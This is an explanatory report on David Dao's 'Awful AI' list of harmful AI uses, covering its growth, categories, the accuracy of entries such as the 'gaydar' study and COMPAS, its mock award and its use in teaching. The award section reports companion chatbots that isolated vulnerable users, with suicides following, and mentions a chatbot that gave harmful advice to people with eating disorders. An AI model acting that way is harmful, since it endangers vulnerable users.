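# Awful AI, David Dao's list of harmful uses of artificial intelligence

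## What is Awful AI, and how has it grown?

Awful AI is a public list of uses of artificial intelligence that its compilers consider discriminatory, intrusive, deceptive or dangerous. David Dao, a machine-learning researcher, started it in 2018 as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, and volunteers have added to it since. It is hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, although it contains no software. In March 2026, Dao's *Awful AI* was one long page with 61 entries in eight categories, from discrimination to autonomous weapons. An entry usually covers a product, a system or a practice. The entry on COMPAS, a program that courts in Wisconsin use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, has a one-line summary, a paragraph of detail that opens at a click, and links to the manufacturer's site and to press coverage.

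A shorter section below the entries covers what Dao calls "contestational" AI, meaning research and tools that resist or repair harmful AI. Its sixteen items include differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what an analysis can reveal about any one person, and AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every ad it blocks to confuse the companies tracking the user. The page ends with the annual Awful AI Award, a mock prize.

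This report uses some GitHub terms. A repository is a project folder on the site, with a public record of every change. The README is the text on a repository's front page, and Awful AI consists almost entirely of its README. A commit is one saved change. An issue is a public comment thread that any user can open. A pull request is a proposed edit, which the maintainer accepts or rejects. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and an old fork preserves an earlier version of the list. A star is a user's bookmark and only a rough sign of attention.

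At the top of the README, Dao writes that today's AI treats people unfairly, is open to attack and is hard to control. He says that worrying uses of it keep appearing and that the list "aims to track all of them". He also hopes the list will prompt discussion of technology that could prevent such uses ("to fight back!"). At the foot of the page, he waives his copyright under CC0, a standard legal text for placing a work in the public domain, so anyone may copy, alter or republish what he wrote. The waiver names only Dao, though other people wrote some of the entries.

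### Dao's reasons for starting it

Dao tells the story in an essay also titled *Awful AI* (2022), which he wrote for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. In 2016 he was a software engineer in Silicon Valley, working on programs that control self-driving cars; a PyCon speaker biography, *David Dao*, lists his employer as Mercedes-Benz's research arm. The work raised a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should kill. If the brakes fail, should the car hit the pedestrians ahead or swerve into a pole and perhaps kill its passenger? Dao worried more about what a car might learn from its training data than about the dilemma itself. It could learn to base its choice on the number of people in its path, or on the gender, age or nationality that image recognition assigns to them.

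He assumed at first that the few people in charge of such systems would watch for these failures. He then left for a PhD, hoping to make AI more trustworthy, and read a news article about a start-up that sold "bias-free" hiring through AI analysis of video. He was alarmed that employers would use a poorly understood technology to make one of the most important decisions in a person's life, and that it could spread bias rather than remove it. A hiring program learns from records of past hires, which may go back decades and reflect the preferences of whoever did the hiring, and it can repeat those preferences at a scale no single recruiter could manage. Dao started the list to draw attention to this.

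He does not name the start-up, but HireVue is a fair guess. It is the first entry in the earliest surviving fork of *Awful AI*, which describes it as an app that scans an applicant's face and tells companies whether the person is worth hiring.

Just before saying that he started the list, Dao's essay mentions recruiting software that taught itself to prefer men and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Reuters reported on this internal Amazon tool in October 2018, when the list was already online. The early fork doesn't mention the tool, and the ages given in Ecosyste.ms' *daviddao/awful-ai issues and pull requests*, a page from an index of open-source projects, date Dao's first issue to about the spring of that year. The Amazon story probably confirmed his concern rather than causing it.

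Dao's research was related to the contestational part of the list. His doctorate, according to the World Economic Forum's *David Dao*, dealt with data valuation, which measures how much particular training data contributes to a model. In the essay he points to Kara, a research project of his that explores ways to stop developers from building AI on people's data without their consent. The Foresight Institute's *David Dao* lists his later roles as co-founder and chief scientist of GainForest, a non-profit that applies technology to climate and biodiversity, and research lead at Protocol Labs. His other work matters for the list because outside edits need approval from him or someone he trusts with it. ZME Science's *This guy keeps track of scary AI usages*, published while he was still a doctoral student, noted that he seemed busy with other ventures and had not updated the page for a few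 months.

### Counting the entries

The entries can be counted in four versions of the list. The early fork describes a paper on algorithmic fairness as recent, and that paper won a prize at a machine-learning conference in 2018, so the fork dates from that year. A second fork dates from 2020, since it has an entry on Genderify, a service that guessed people's gender from their names and closed that summer. A third fork, by the user ellyjonez, survives on a mirror of GitHub. It covers ChatGPT but not yet "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that unsettled a New York Times columnist in February 2023, so its text dates from the start of that year. The fourth version is the main list as of March 2026. The figures below include every item in the harm categories, with each weapons project counted separately, and leave out the contestational part and the award. The two oldest copies have lost their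 headings, so their items appear under the headings that later versions give them.

| Category | 2018 | 2020 | Early 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 7 | 13 | 26 | 26 |
| Influencing, disinformation and fakes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Surveillance | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Social credit systems | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Misleading platforms and scams | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomous weapons and military | – | 4 | 6 | 8 |
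| Accelerating the climate emergency | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| Data crimes | – | – | – | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **33** | **52** | **61** |

The list nearly doubled in its first two years or so, then added nineteen entries over the next two to three years and only nine in the three years after that. It had added scams and weapons as topics by 2020, climate by early 2023, and "data crimes", which covers the use of artists' and writers' work to train models, by 2026.

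Users helped shape the new categories. One opened an issue in 2018 titled "AI scams, so terrible they aren't even AI", and Dao added a section on scams in about early 2019. Another proposed adding an automated machine gun at around the same time, before the list had a category for weapons. The climate category seems to have begun with Dao himself, who asked in an issue from about early 2020 whether helping the fossil-fuel industry with AI counted as awful. When a user proposed a "privacy erosion" category for Clearview AI, a company that built a face-recognition database from social-media photographs, the company was listed in the surveillance category instead.

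All seventeen original entries remain on the list, as do all later additions, so the total counts every entry ever added, whether or not the system still exists. Several of the original entries became broader. HireVue became part of an entry on sexist recruiting, together with PredictiveHire and Amazon, and the health insurer Vitality became the example in an entry on insurers that set prices using fitness-tracker data. The tools section had more turnover. Two browser extensions in the early fork, Data Selfie and B.S. Detector, were gone by 2020, after a user reported that the first had shut down and the link to the second was dead.

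Dao gave a much higher figure in the 2022 essay, writing that the list had grown to include "hundreds of applications". The list held somewhere between 33 and 52 entries at the time, and it has never reached a hundred, even counting the contestational items and the awards. Some entries do cover several systems. The one on racist image recognition covers Google, Amazon and Zoom, and the one on fossil fuels names four oil companies. But most cover only one, and the 52 entries of early 2023 would have had to average almost four to reach even two hundred. Paul van der Laken's estimate is closer. His blog post on *Awful AI* described an early version as containing "a few dozen applications".

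### Contributors, stars and editions

GitHub listed 19 contributors and 76 commits in March 2026, but the work is unevenly shared. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *daviddao / awful-ai* recorded 70 commits by 19 authors and a score of 0.314 for how widely the work was distributed, meaning that people other than the busiest author made 31.4 per cent of the commits. One person, presumably Dao, made the other 48.

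Still, a few outsiders shaped the list considerably. One user, Rubiel1, sent five pull requests. One of these added four examples of discrimination, another was headed "Skin", and a third was about an algorithm for PhD admissions. The list now has entries on Google's dermatology app, which could misjudge darker skin, and on GRADE, a program that filtered applicants at the University of Texas. Contributions like these help explain why the discrimination category doubled between 2020 and early 2023 while surveillance gained one entry.

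Most of this activity came early. By about February 2025, users and Dao had opened 65 issues and pull requests (proposed edits), 55 of which were roughly four years old or older. Twenty-four were still open, including seven pull requests. The last outside addition traceable in this record is Modern Intelligence, a company that makes AI for tracking military targets. The user ellyjonez, who owns the third fork, proposed it in 2023, and it is now on the list.

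The list also gained GitHub stars faster in its early years. Ecosyste.ms counted 6,853 in mid-2024, about six years after the list began, an average of about ninety a month. By February 2026 the total was 7,415, with ten new stars in the preceding thirty days, according to SourcePulse's *awful-ai*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects. These totals are large for a single page of text, but they count everyone who once bookmarked it, and GitHub users rarely remove a star.

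Dao tried once to publish the list in fixed editions. On 16 January 2022 he deposited version 1.0.0, the "2021 Edition", on Zenodo, a research archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier for citation. The release, *Awful AI* (2022), lists contributors' affiliations including ETH Zurich, Microsoft and Macquarie University. The accompanying note set out a plan to publish a new version every year, but Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* showed only one version in June 2024, and the Zenodo record still showed no other in February 2026. The README still gives the Zenodo record as a way to cite the list, though that version predates ChatGPT and lacks both the entries on chatbots that invent facts and the whole category of data crimes.

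### The last edit

The main list was probably last updated between November 2024 and early 2025. Dao called for nominations for the 2024 award around November 2024, and the README names the winner, so he must have edited it after that. In February 2026, SourcePulse listed the last commit as "1 year ago" and marked the project inactive.

The latest event in the list's 61 entries is the lawsuit in which The New York Times accused OpenAI and Microsoft of copyright infringement, filed at the end of December 2023. Three others date from that month or just before it: the removal of LAION-5B, a huge set of links to images for training AI, after researchers found suspected child abuse material in it; press reports on the Israeli army's targeting system in Gaza; and a companion app called Digi. For 2024, the list has only the text of the award. As of March 2026, it had nothing for 2025 or 2026.

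Users kept posting to the repository for a time. In 2023 one proposed an entry on a chatbot that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders, and in 2024 another suggested one on YouTube fraud. Both issues were still open in early 2025, and neither case was on the list a year later.

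## What does the list count as awful, and are its entries sound?

Dao sorts the 61 entries into eight categories. These were their sizes in March 2026, with one example from each.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 26 | PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen and may keep sending police to the same minority neighbourhoods |
| Influencing, disinformation and fakes | 9 | Deepfakes, synthetic images or videos of real people |
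| Surveillance | 8 | WeChat's automatic censorship of private messages |
| Autonomous weapons and military | 8 | Robot dogs that carry guns |
| Data crimes | 3 | Image generators that learned from artists' work without their consent |
| Accelerating the climate emergency | 3 | Oil companies' use of AI to find and extract more oil and gas |
| Social credit systems | 2 | Health insurers that set prices using fitness-tracker data |
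| Misleading platforms and scams | 2 | Sophia, a show robot that gives a false impression of what AI can do |

Discrimination makes up 43 per cent of the list, nearly three times the share of the next category, partly because of how entries are classified. The cameras that Hikvision marketed as able to recognise Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China, are listed under discrimination but would fit equally well under surveillance. The category also includes a formula that Stanford's hospital used to allocate its first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine. The formula gave priority to only seven of more than 1,300 frontline residents (doctors in training), which was unfair to junior staff but isn't what most people mean by discrimination.

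The Stanford formula also shows how loosely the list uses the term "AI", since the formula applied rules that people wrote rather than rules learned from data. Some entries are products in use, such as Clearview AI's face-recognition database, but others aren't systems. The entry on inferring criminality from faces is about a research paper, and "attention engineering" is a business practice that includes Facebook notifications and YouTube's autoplay. Palantir's entry is a single sentence about what the company sells and mentions no harm. The harm in the entry on the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft is one side's allegation.

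The entries also differ in whether anyone has come to harm. SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, operated for years before a court ruled in 2020 that it violated human rights. DeepGestalt identifies some rare genetic disorders from a photograph of a patient's face, and the worry is that employers or insurers might one day use it to turn people away. The entry on Digi, a companion app, describes its features and popularity but contains no complaint. The list's 61 entries are therefore things that worried somebody, and their number doesn't measure how often AI does harm.

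### How an entry gets in

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose an entry, and the maintainer decides whether to add it. The list has no written criteria, and the closest substitute is the introduction to each category. The one for discrimination covers applications that "have raised concerns due to their potential for discrimination", which would admit almost anything that a journalist has criticised.

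In 2018 Dao opened an issue titled "Formal criteria for being awful", which drew five comments and was still open in early 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Other issue titles in the same index show where users wanted clearer distinctions, such as "Conflating poor performance with structural bias", also from 2018. The two problems need different remedies. Google's dermatology app learned from images of which only 3.5 per cent came from people with darker skin, and more such images might fix the problem. If a hiring program trained on sexist decisions works as designed, better engineering alone won't help. The list's discrimination category includes both kinds of entry without separating them.

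Another user asked in 2018 why the list had nothing about robotics and self-driving cars. That thread drew twelve comments and also stayed open. Robots later appeared on the list as weapons, but in March 2026 it still had no entry on self-driving cars, which had first made Dao worry about AI. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, is listed only for "God View", a tool that let employees watch customers' movements. Dao did close his own issue on fossil fuels, which apparently led to the climate category.

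In about 2019, users suggested entries on Speech2Face, a system that reconstructs a person's face from a voice recording, and on dynamic pricing for car sharing. Both suggestions were still open in early 2025, and neither subject is on the list. A use may therefore be missing because Dao rejected it, because he never got round to it or because nobody proposed it.

Four of the list's entries contain claims specific enough to check. They aren't a random sample, so their faults don't show how common errors are among the other 57.

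### The "gaydar" entry

The "AI-based Gaydar" entry concerns a study that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released in September 2017. Its detailed text begins with the claim that AI "can accurately guess whether people are gay or straight" from photos of their faces. This wording comes from the press; the Irish Times' *AI can tell from photo whether you're gay or straight* opens with an almost identical sentence. The 2018 fork of Dao's list already had this wording, and the current version still calls the study "new research". Only the one-line summary, which the fork lacks, is more careful: "AI claimed to identify sexual orientation".

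Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photos from a dating website, about half of them showing people looking for a same-sex partner. An existing face-recognition network turned each photo into 4,096 numbers. The researchers compressed these to 500 and fitted a standard statistical formula to predict which sex the person was seeking. The data scientist Jeremy Howard (2017), in his review of the study, describes this method as one that beginners learn in their first lesson. With one photo per person, the model scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. With five photos, it scored 91 and 83 per cent. Human judges shown the same kind of photos scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women.

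These percentages are easy to misread. Kosinski and Wang explain in *Author Note* that, when the model compared one gay man with one straight man, it could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder, because most people in the crowd are straight. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay, 47 of the 100 highest-scoring men were gay. The model did better among the top ten, nine of whom were gay.

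Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, make the same point with a simpler test. Suppose that 4 per cent of people are gay and that the test classifies 90 per cent of gay people and 90 per cent of straight people correctly. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 36 of the 40 who are gay, but also 96 of the 960 who are straight. Only 36 of the 132 flagged people, or 27 per cent, are gay. Even a test that identified every gay person would have to classify roughly 96 per cent of straight people correctly for half of those it flagged to be gay. Gelman and colleagues object to extending the study's classification results from a balanced set of dating photos to the general population, but they do not reject the results themselves.

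Critics also dispute what the model detects. Wang and Kosinski argued that it picks up face shape, which they linked to a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Critics argued that it picks up grooming instead. The essay *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* points out that the average straight woman in the study's composite pictures seems to wear eyeshadow. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested the same kind of model on 20,910 new dating photos, and it scored 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women. When Leuner blurred the photos until little more than the main colours remained, a model still scored 63 and 72 per cent, so much of the signal can't be fine facial detail. But changing the make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle in a set of test portraits did not change the model's answers, and Leuner left the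 question open.

The study's basic finding has held up, then, but "accurately guess" is misleading about what anyone could learn from one photo of a stranger. This matters even in an entry meant as a warning, because the danger depends on how well the technology works. If it works, it can expose people in countries that punish homosexuality. Kosinski and Wang say they published to warn of this, and deny having built a "gaydar". If it works badly, officials or employers may still trust it. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) raise this second concern in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. They treat the study as a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces, and argue that unsound theories lead to harmful uses, but the entry mentions neither their argument nor Kosinski and Wang's warning.

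The wording varies between two other entries on reading faces. In one, the company Faception "claims" it can spot terrorists and professional poker players. In the other, on criminality, a program "judges if you're a criminal from your facial features", with no such qualification. That entry appears to be based on a paper that Andrews and colleagues criticise, in which Wu and Zhang reported 89.5 per cent accuracy on Chinese identity photos.

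### COMPAS and human judgement

According to the list, COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, "is biased against blacks" and "performs worse than a human evaluator".

The first has serious evidence behind it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on regulation, recounts that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have a low-risk rating. The manufacturer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true, because when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score generally can't mean the same thing for each group and also make each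 kind of error equally often in both. Whether COMPAS is biased therefore depends partly on which standard of fairness one chooses, and the entry doesn't mention that choice.

The second claim is weaker. It probably derives from Dressel and Farid (2018), *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, though none of the entry's three links goes to that paper. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The participants' predictions were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism* reported 67 per cent for the participants, which is probably the score of their majority verdicts. Dressel and Farid concluded only that COMPAS was "no more accurate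 or fair" than people with little or no expertise. The participants weren't judges or probation officers, though "human evaluator" might suggest that they were.

Later findings differed even more from the entry. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64 per cent accuracy for people and 65 for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid had told volunteers after each answer whether it was correct, which helped them learn, and nearly half of the defendants in the data had reoffended. Lin and colleagues then varied both conditions. When they asked about violent crime, for which only 11 per cent of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it.

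COMPAS's 89 per cent score is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because a program that predicted "no" for every defendant would have scored the same, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also compared how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk, and the algorithms again did better. Scientific American reported that researchers behind the earlier study contested the new findings.

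On this evidence, COMPAS is about as accurate as untrained volunteers in one setting and more accurate in others. The first finding alone would have been serious enough criticism for the list. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using two pieces of information nearly matched COMPAS, which uses 137. In 2020, a user asked for a change to the entry's tone in an issue titled "Description of COMPAS should be updated to sound less racist". The issue is closed, and the phrase "biased against blacks" was still in the entry in March 2026.

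### Sesame Credit and the Chinese state

The summary of the entry "Social Credit System" reads "China's algorithmic social credit scoring system", but the details describe a different system, Sesame Credit, which scores people from 350 to 950 on factors including their consumer habits and "interpersonal relationships".

Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, launched Sesame Credit as a private score in 2015. Users with high scores could get benefits such as renting things without a deposit. The Chinese government's social credit system, which it outlined in 2014, is mostly a collection of records and blacklists covering businesses as well as people. One blacklist names people who have not obeyed court judgments, and it can stop them from buying plane tickets. Some cities have experimented with scores, but the state does not give every citizen a national score.

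Sesame Credit has used the courts' blacklist in its scoring, so the two have some connection. The entry would also be fair under a different title, because Dao's category covers any system that uses people's behaviour to decide their access to services, including those run by private insurers. But a reader who took the summary at face value would believe that the Chinese state rates its citizens from 350 to 950.

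### The carbon figure

The entry on AI's environmental footprint puts the emissions from training some popular large models at about 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as 300 round-trip flights between New York and San Francisco. It attributes the figure to researchers at the University of Massachusetts but links only to an article on Earth.org, an environmental news site.

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell and colleagues, 2019) gives this figure as an estimate for a neural architecture search, an automated process that tries many possible designs for a model to find a better one, rather than for training a popular model. The paper's estimate for a single training run of BERT, a language model that was popular at the time, is about 1,400 pounds, less than a four-hundredth as much.

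The estimate for the search was also far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) explained that the engineers had run the search on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best designs. They put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, a figure that also appears in *Primer* (2021), a paper on a later search. The number on Dao's list equals 284 tonnes, nearly ninety times as much. A new model also doesn't need its own search. The design this search produced, the Evolved Transformer, saved an estimated 48.5 tonnes when Google used it to train a single chatbot, about fifteen times what the search had emitted.

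The entry is still right that training large models can emit a great deal of carbon, although its evidence is for something else. Patterson and colleagues estimated 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released in 2020, almost double the figure on the list. Emissions depend heavily on how and where the training happens. Patterson and others calculated in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that a more efficient model, better chips and a well-chosen data centre could together cut the emissions of one training job 65-fold.

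The climate category had two entries in early 2023 and has three now, and the one on AI's footprint is apparently the new one. If so, somebody added the figure about two years or more after Patterson and colleagues had corrected it, so the entry's age doesn't explain the mistake.

### Press sources and few revisions

The four entries contain different errors, but each makes the technology look more alarming or less competent than the evidence supports. Such errors are a natural risk when contributors are looking for awful things and take their facts from news stories, because reporters have their own reasons to lead with the most striking number. Twenty of the 61 entries have only one link, in most cases to a news article. Some entries are better sourced. The SyRI entry, for example, links to the court's decision, so readers can check it.

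The entries' shortness only partly excuses their omissions. One clause would be enough to say that the 91 per cent came from comparing pairs, and the editors of the AI Incident Database, a later collection, label the same study "pairwise classification". The larger problem is that entries change so little once they are added. The gaydar text predates the replication, and the COMPAS entry does not reflect the work of Lin and colleagues, which appeared in 2020, when the list was still growing quickly.

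Dao could fairly reply that his stated aims are to raise awareness and "spur discussion", and that an entry can do both without settling a scientific argument. At least one of these entries did prompt discussion. In 2020 a user opened an issue titled "Is the gaydar AI actually accurate?", which by early 2025 had drawn sixteen comments, the most of any thread on the repository.

That defence supports the choice of subjects better than the facts about them. All four entries raise subjects worth arguing about. But the discussion took place in a separate part of the repository, the issue was still open in early 2025, and the sentence it questioned remains on the front page. The same page invites readers to cite the list, and someone who does may well copy the figure of 626,000 pounds without reading the discussion.

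## How has the list been used in teaching and advocacy?

Dao campaigns most openly in the annual Awful AI Award, which began as a prize for research papers. In the 2020 fork, Dao announces a "scariest paper award" for the most unethical research at a leading conference and names two papers. One presents a program that draws a stranger's face from a voice recording. The other uses more than a million images from left- and right-leaning news outlets to predict an image's political leaning and adjust it. Dao labelled the first "Surveillance" and the second "Discrimination" but didn't explain why either was unethical. The voice program does much the same thing as Speech2Face, which was never listed.

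In the current README, the 2019 winner is the conference itself. The text still promises examples "listed below", but the two papers no longer appear. Dao gives these winners and reasons:

| Year | Winner | Prize | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and its reviewers | Scary research | They accepted unethical papers |
| 2020 | Google Research and "the AI Twitter community" | Awful role model | Google fired Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over her research on large language models; Twitter users mobbed researchers such as Anima Anandkumar, who had led the campaign to rename the NIPS conference NeurIPS |
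| 2021 | Fast Company, a business magazine, and Checkr, a background-check company | Awful media reporting | The magazine honoured Checkr for "fair" hiring, although Checkr had faced dozens of lawsuits over mistakes in its reports |
| 2022 | Commercial image generators, such as DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Lensa | Awful data stealing | Their makers used artists' work without consent or payment and put artists out of business |
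| 2023 | The Israel Defense Forces | Awful AI in warfare | An AI platform called "the Gospel" sped up the choice of bombing targets and increased the number of strikes in Gaza |
| 2024 | AI companion chatbots | Awful AI in mental health | Addictive companions isolated vulnerable users, and suicides followed, including that of a 14-year-old |

As of March 2026, Dao had named no winner for 2025.

The first two prizes went to people and institutions in AI research. Later ones went to a magazine, companies selling products and an army, though the award's introduction still congratulates only "AI researchers, companies and media". The first four award texts are sarcastic congratulations and contain no demands. The 2023 text drops the congratulations and calls for international regulation of military AI, and the 2024 text calls for "immediate regulatory action".

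A mock prize works by embarrassing the winner. AI researchers use GitHub and care what their colleagues think, so the early prizes might have embarrassed them. The Israeli army probably never noticed its prize. The later prizes make more sense as messages to the list's readers, which makes the quality of the argument more important. The 2024 text attributes two deaths to companion chatbots, a causal claim that needs far more support than a few mocking sentences can provide. The only company it names is Character.AI, which has no entry on the list.

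Dao probably picked most of the winners himself. He opened an issue calling for nominations in 2024, and it had drawn one comment by early 2025. Ecosyste.ms shows no such call for any earlier year.

### Did the award change NeurIPS?

Dao later added a note to the 2019 prize, saying that NeurIPS 2020 "has since implemented ethical reviews that flag and reject unethical papers". He doesn't claim credit for the reviews or explain why the conference introduced them. No other winner's text mentions a change of behaviour.

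Dao criticised the 2019 conference for accepting unethical papers, and the next conference began screening for them. The case for a connection rests on this timing. Some of the organisers may well have seen the prize, since its audience overlaps with theirs. But a large conference has many critics, and an ethics review needs the agreement of people who may never have heard of Awful AI. The timing is not enough to credit Dao with the reform without an organiser who cites the prize or a record of the decision that mentions it.

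### Tools for resisting harmful AI

The contestational part of the list is a more practical kind of advocacy. It now has six lines of research and ten projects, up from five and six in the 2020 fork. Three of the research lines concern privacy: differential privacy, secure computation (calculating with data that stays encrypted or split up) and trusted hardware, which runs a program in a sealed part of a computer. The others are fairness, defences against inputs designed to fool a model, and language models that cite sources for their statements.

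Differential privacy has an exact definition. A method M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so the result reveals little about that person. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

An old survey technique meets this standard. Suppose a university asks its students whether they have ever cheated. Each student secretly flips a coin. On heads, the student answers truthfully. On tails, the student flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that a student cheated, but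 the university can still estimate the total, because the share of "yes" answers is a quarter plus half the true share of students who have cheated. If 40 per cent say "yes", about 30 per cent have cheated.

Readers can use most of the ten projects straight away. Have I Been Trained lets artists search the datasets behind large image generators and flag links to their own work. The project then works with the dataset's creators to remove those links, so that future models won't learn from them. It can't undo what existing models have learned, and it can't search a dataset that a company keeps private. Dao criticises OpenAI and Midjourney for that secrecy in his 2022 award, so the tool is least effective against two of the companies that prompted the prize.

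Four more projects protect individuals. AdNauseam and TrackMeNot hide a person's real behaviour among fake clicks and fake searches, and Facebook Container separates Facebook from the rest of a user's browsing. BLM Privacy covers protesters' faces with an opaque mask because software can recognise blurred faces. Another three projects help developers examine their data and models. The last two, the fact-checking site Snopes and Evil AI Cartoons, are for the general public, and the cartoons come with blog posts meant to start discussions.

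These remedies are a poor match for the harms on the list. Discrimination is the largest category, but most of the tools for individuals concern tracking and privacy. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program will find little here to help contest the decision. None of the sixteen items addresses autonomous weapons.

In about 2020 one toolmaker proposed adding his own project, Camera Adversaria, to the section, and another user proposed a set of "protective optimization technologies". Both pull requests were still open in early 2025, and neither project is on the list. By then a user had reported that the link to TrackMeNot was dead.

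### Press and campaigners

Journalists have mostly used the list as a source of examples. The Los Angeles radio station KPFK broadcast *Some Awful AI with David Dao*, in which Gallagher interviewed Dao about predictive policing, fake-news bots, social credit and other subjects. Dao also talked about AI that helps to combat such uses.

ZME Science retold many of the entries for general readers and left out the tools. Its article shows how a loosely written entry can become a false or unsupported claim. Dao's entry on sexist recruiting names three companies but describes bias against women only in Amazon's case. The article says that the other two, HireVue and PredictiveHire, "also ended up doing the same thing". It also treats the Chinese state's social credit system and Sesame Credit as one system. It says that China bans millions of people from travelling because their scores are too low,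 but the bans come from blacklists. It adds that the same system judges their "interpersonal relationships", a phrase from Dao's entry on Sesame Credit.

Campaigning groups have mainly shared links to the list. The Sinar Project, a Malaysian civic-technology organisation, published a resource page in February 2025 that credits Dao and copies his description. The page files the list under "Data, Surveys, Fact Sheets", although the list has no inclusion criteria. Around early 2021, the maintainer of awesome-humane-tech, another GitHub list, told Dao that he had added Awful AI to it.

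### Students and researchers

Few uses in education are documented, and the clearest is a student research project at Northeastern University. In *Data Visualization Best Practice Literature Review*, Harris and Bryant describe a dataset of "irresponsible AI" cases drawn from Awful AI and the AI Incident Database, a larger collection that records individual events. Harris dates the work to a summer research position in 2022. She writes that AI "in its current state is often unfair" and "difficult to control", a summary that closely follows the opening of Dao's README.

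The students wanted to build an interactive atlas for specialists in AI ethics. They imagined a user called Rachel, a doctoral student who might ask whether harm to marginalised groups was growing, or whether companies in rich countries mostly harmed people in poorer ones. Awful AI entries rarely have the information needed to answer such questions, so the project's records included the date of each event, the date the public learned of it, the people affected and the company's location. Harris worked on the dates and Bryant on the classification. But a timeline built from these records would partly reflect when contributors to the two collections were paying attention.

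The project continued after that summer. Its notebook, *irresponsible ai atlas curation*, was last edited in July 2024 and still contains disabled code that splits an Awful AI entry into a name, a link and a description. The project may or may not be related to an earlier one, whose creator opened an issue in 2020 to thank Dao for cases used in a data visualisation. The issue's title doesn't identify that visualisation.

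It is unknown whether reading the list changes what students think, but one study tested a similar exercise with the AI Incident Database. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) cites Awful AI as another attempt to collect such cases. The study took place in the first session of a graduate elective on the ethics of machine learning. Thirty-six students answered at least one of two questionnaires, and 30 answered both. Nearly three-quarters had no earlier training in AI ethics.

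The session lasted 80 minutes. Each student got a different page of ten incidents, so that the class wouldn't look only at recent ones. Students each picked an incident that stood out and noted the source of the story, the field, what had gone wrong, who was responsible, who was harmed and how anyone had dealt with it. Next, teams of four looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The class then discussed the database's limits. Students had three days to complete the second questionnaire.

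Two-thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. Before the session, students most often chose fairness or safety as the most urgent value for responsible AI. Afterwards, more chose safety or accountability and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Prior training seemed to matter, as five of the ten students who had it chose accountability at the end, compared with one of the other twenty. The exercise didn't give students a clearer idea of what engineers should do about the problems.

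Feffer and colleagues warn against generalising from one small class at one university. There was no comparison group, so a good lecture or a lively discussion might have had the same effect as the database. Two of the three researchers taught the course, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The questionnaires covered students' opinions and intentions, but not what they had learned or whether any of them had gone back to the database months later, as most said they would.

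The gain in motivation is the finding most likely to apply to Awful AI. Students said they were surprised by how many things had gone wrong and in which industries, and a short page of examples can surprise people too. At least four students became more aware of concerns about face recognition, one of them after reading that entertainment venues had used it to turn away lawyers. Awful AI includes many similar examples, such as Clearview AI.

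A class that used Awful AI probably wouldn't show the same change in priorities. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the change came from the many accidents in the database, especially those involving self-driving cars, and from how rarely anyone faced consequences. Awful AI has no entry on self-driving cars and 26 on discrimination, so it might lead students to prioritise fairness instead. They might still conclude that nobody is held accountable, but with less justification, because most entries don't record what happened next.

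Other parts of the exercise depend on the database's size and tools. Its table gave each of up to 40 students a separate page of ten incidents, whereas Awful AI's 61 entries would fill about six such pages. Teams could browse related incidents for ideas and search the database to check whether someone had already reported a case. A reader can search Awful AI's single page with a browser, but can't filter it by date or by who was harmed.

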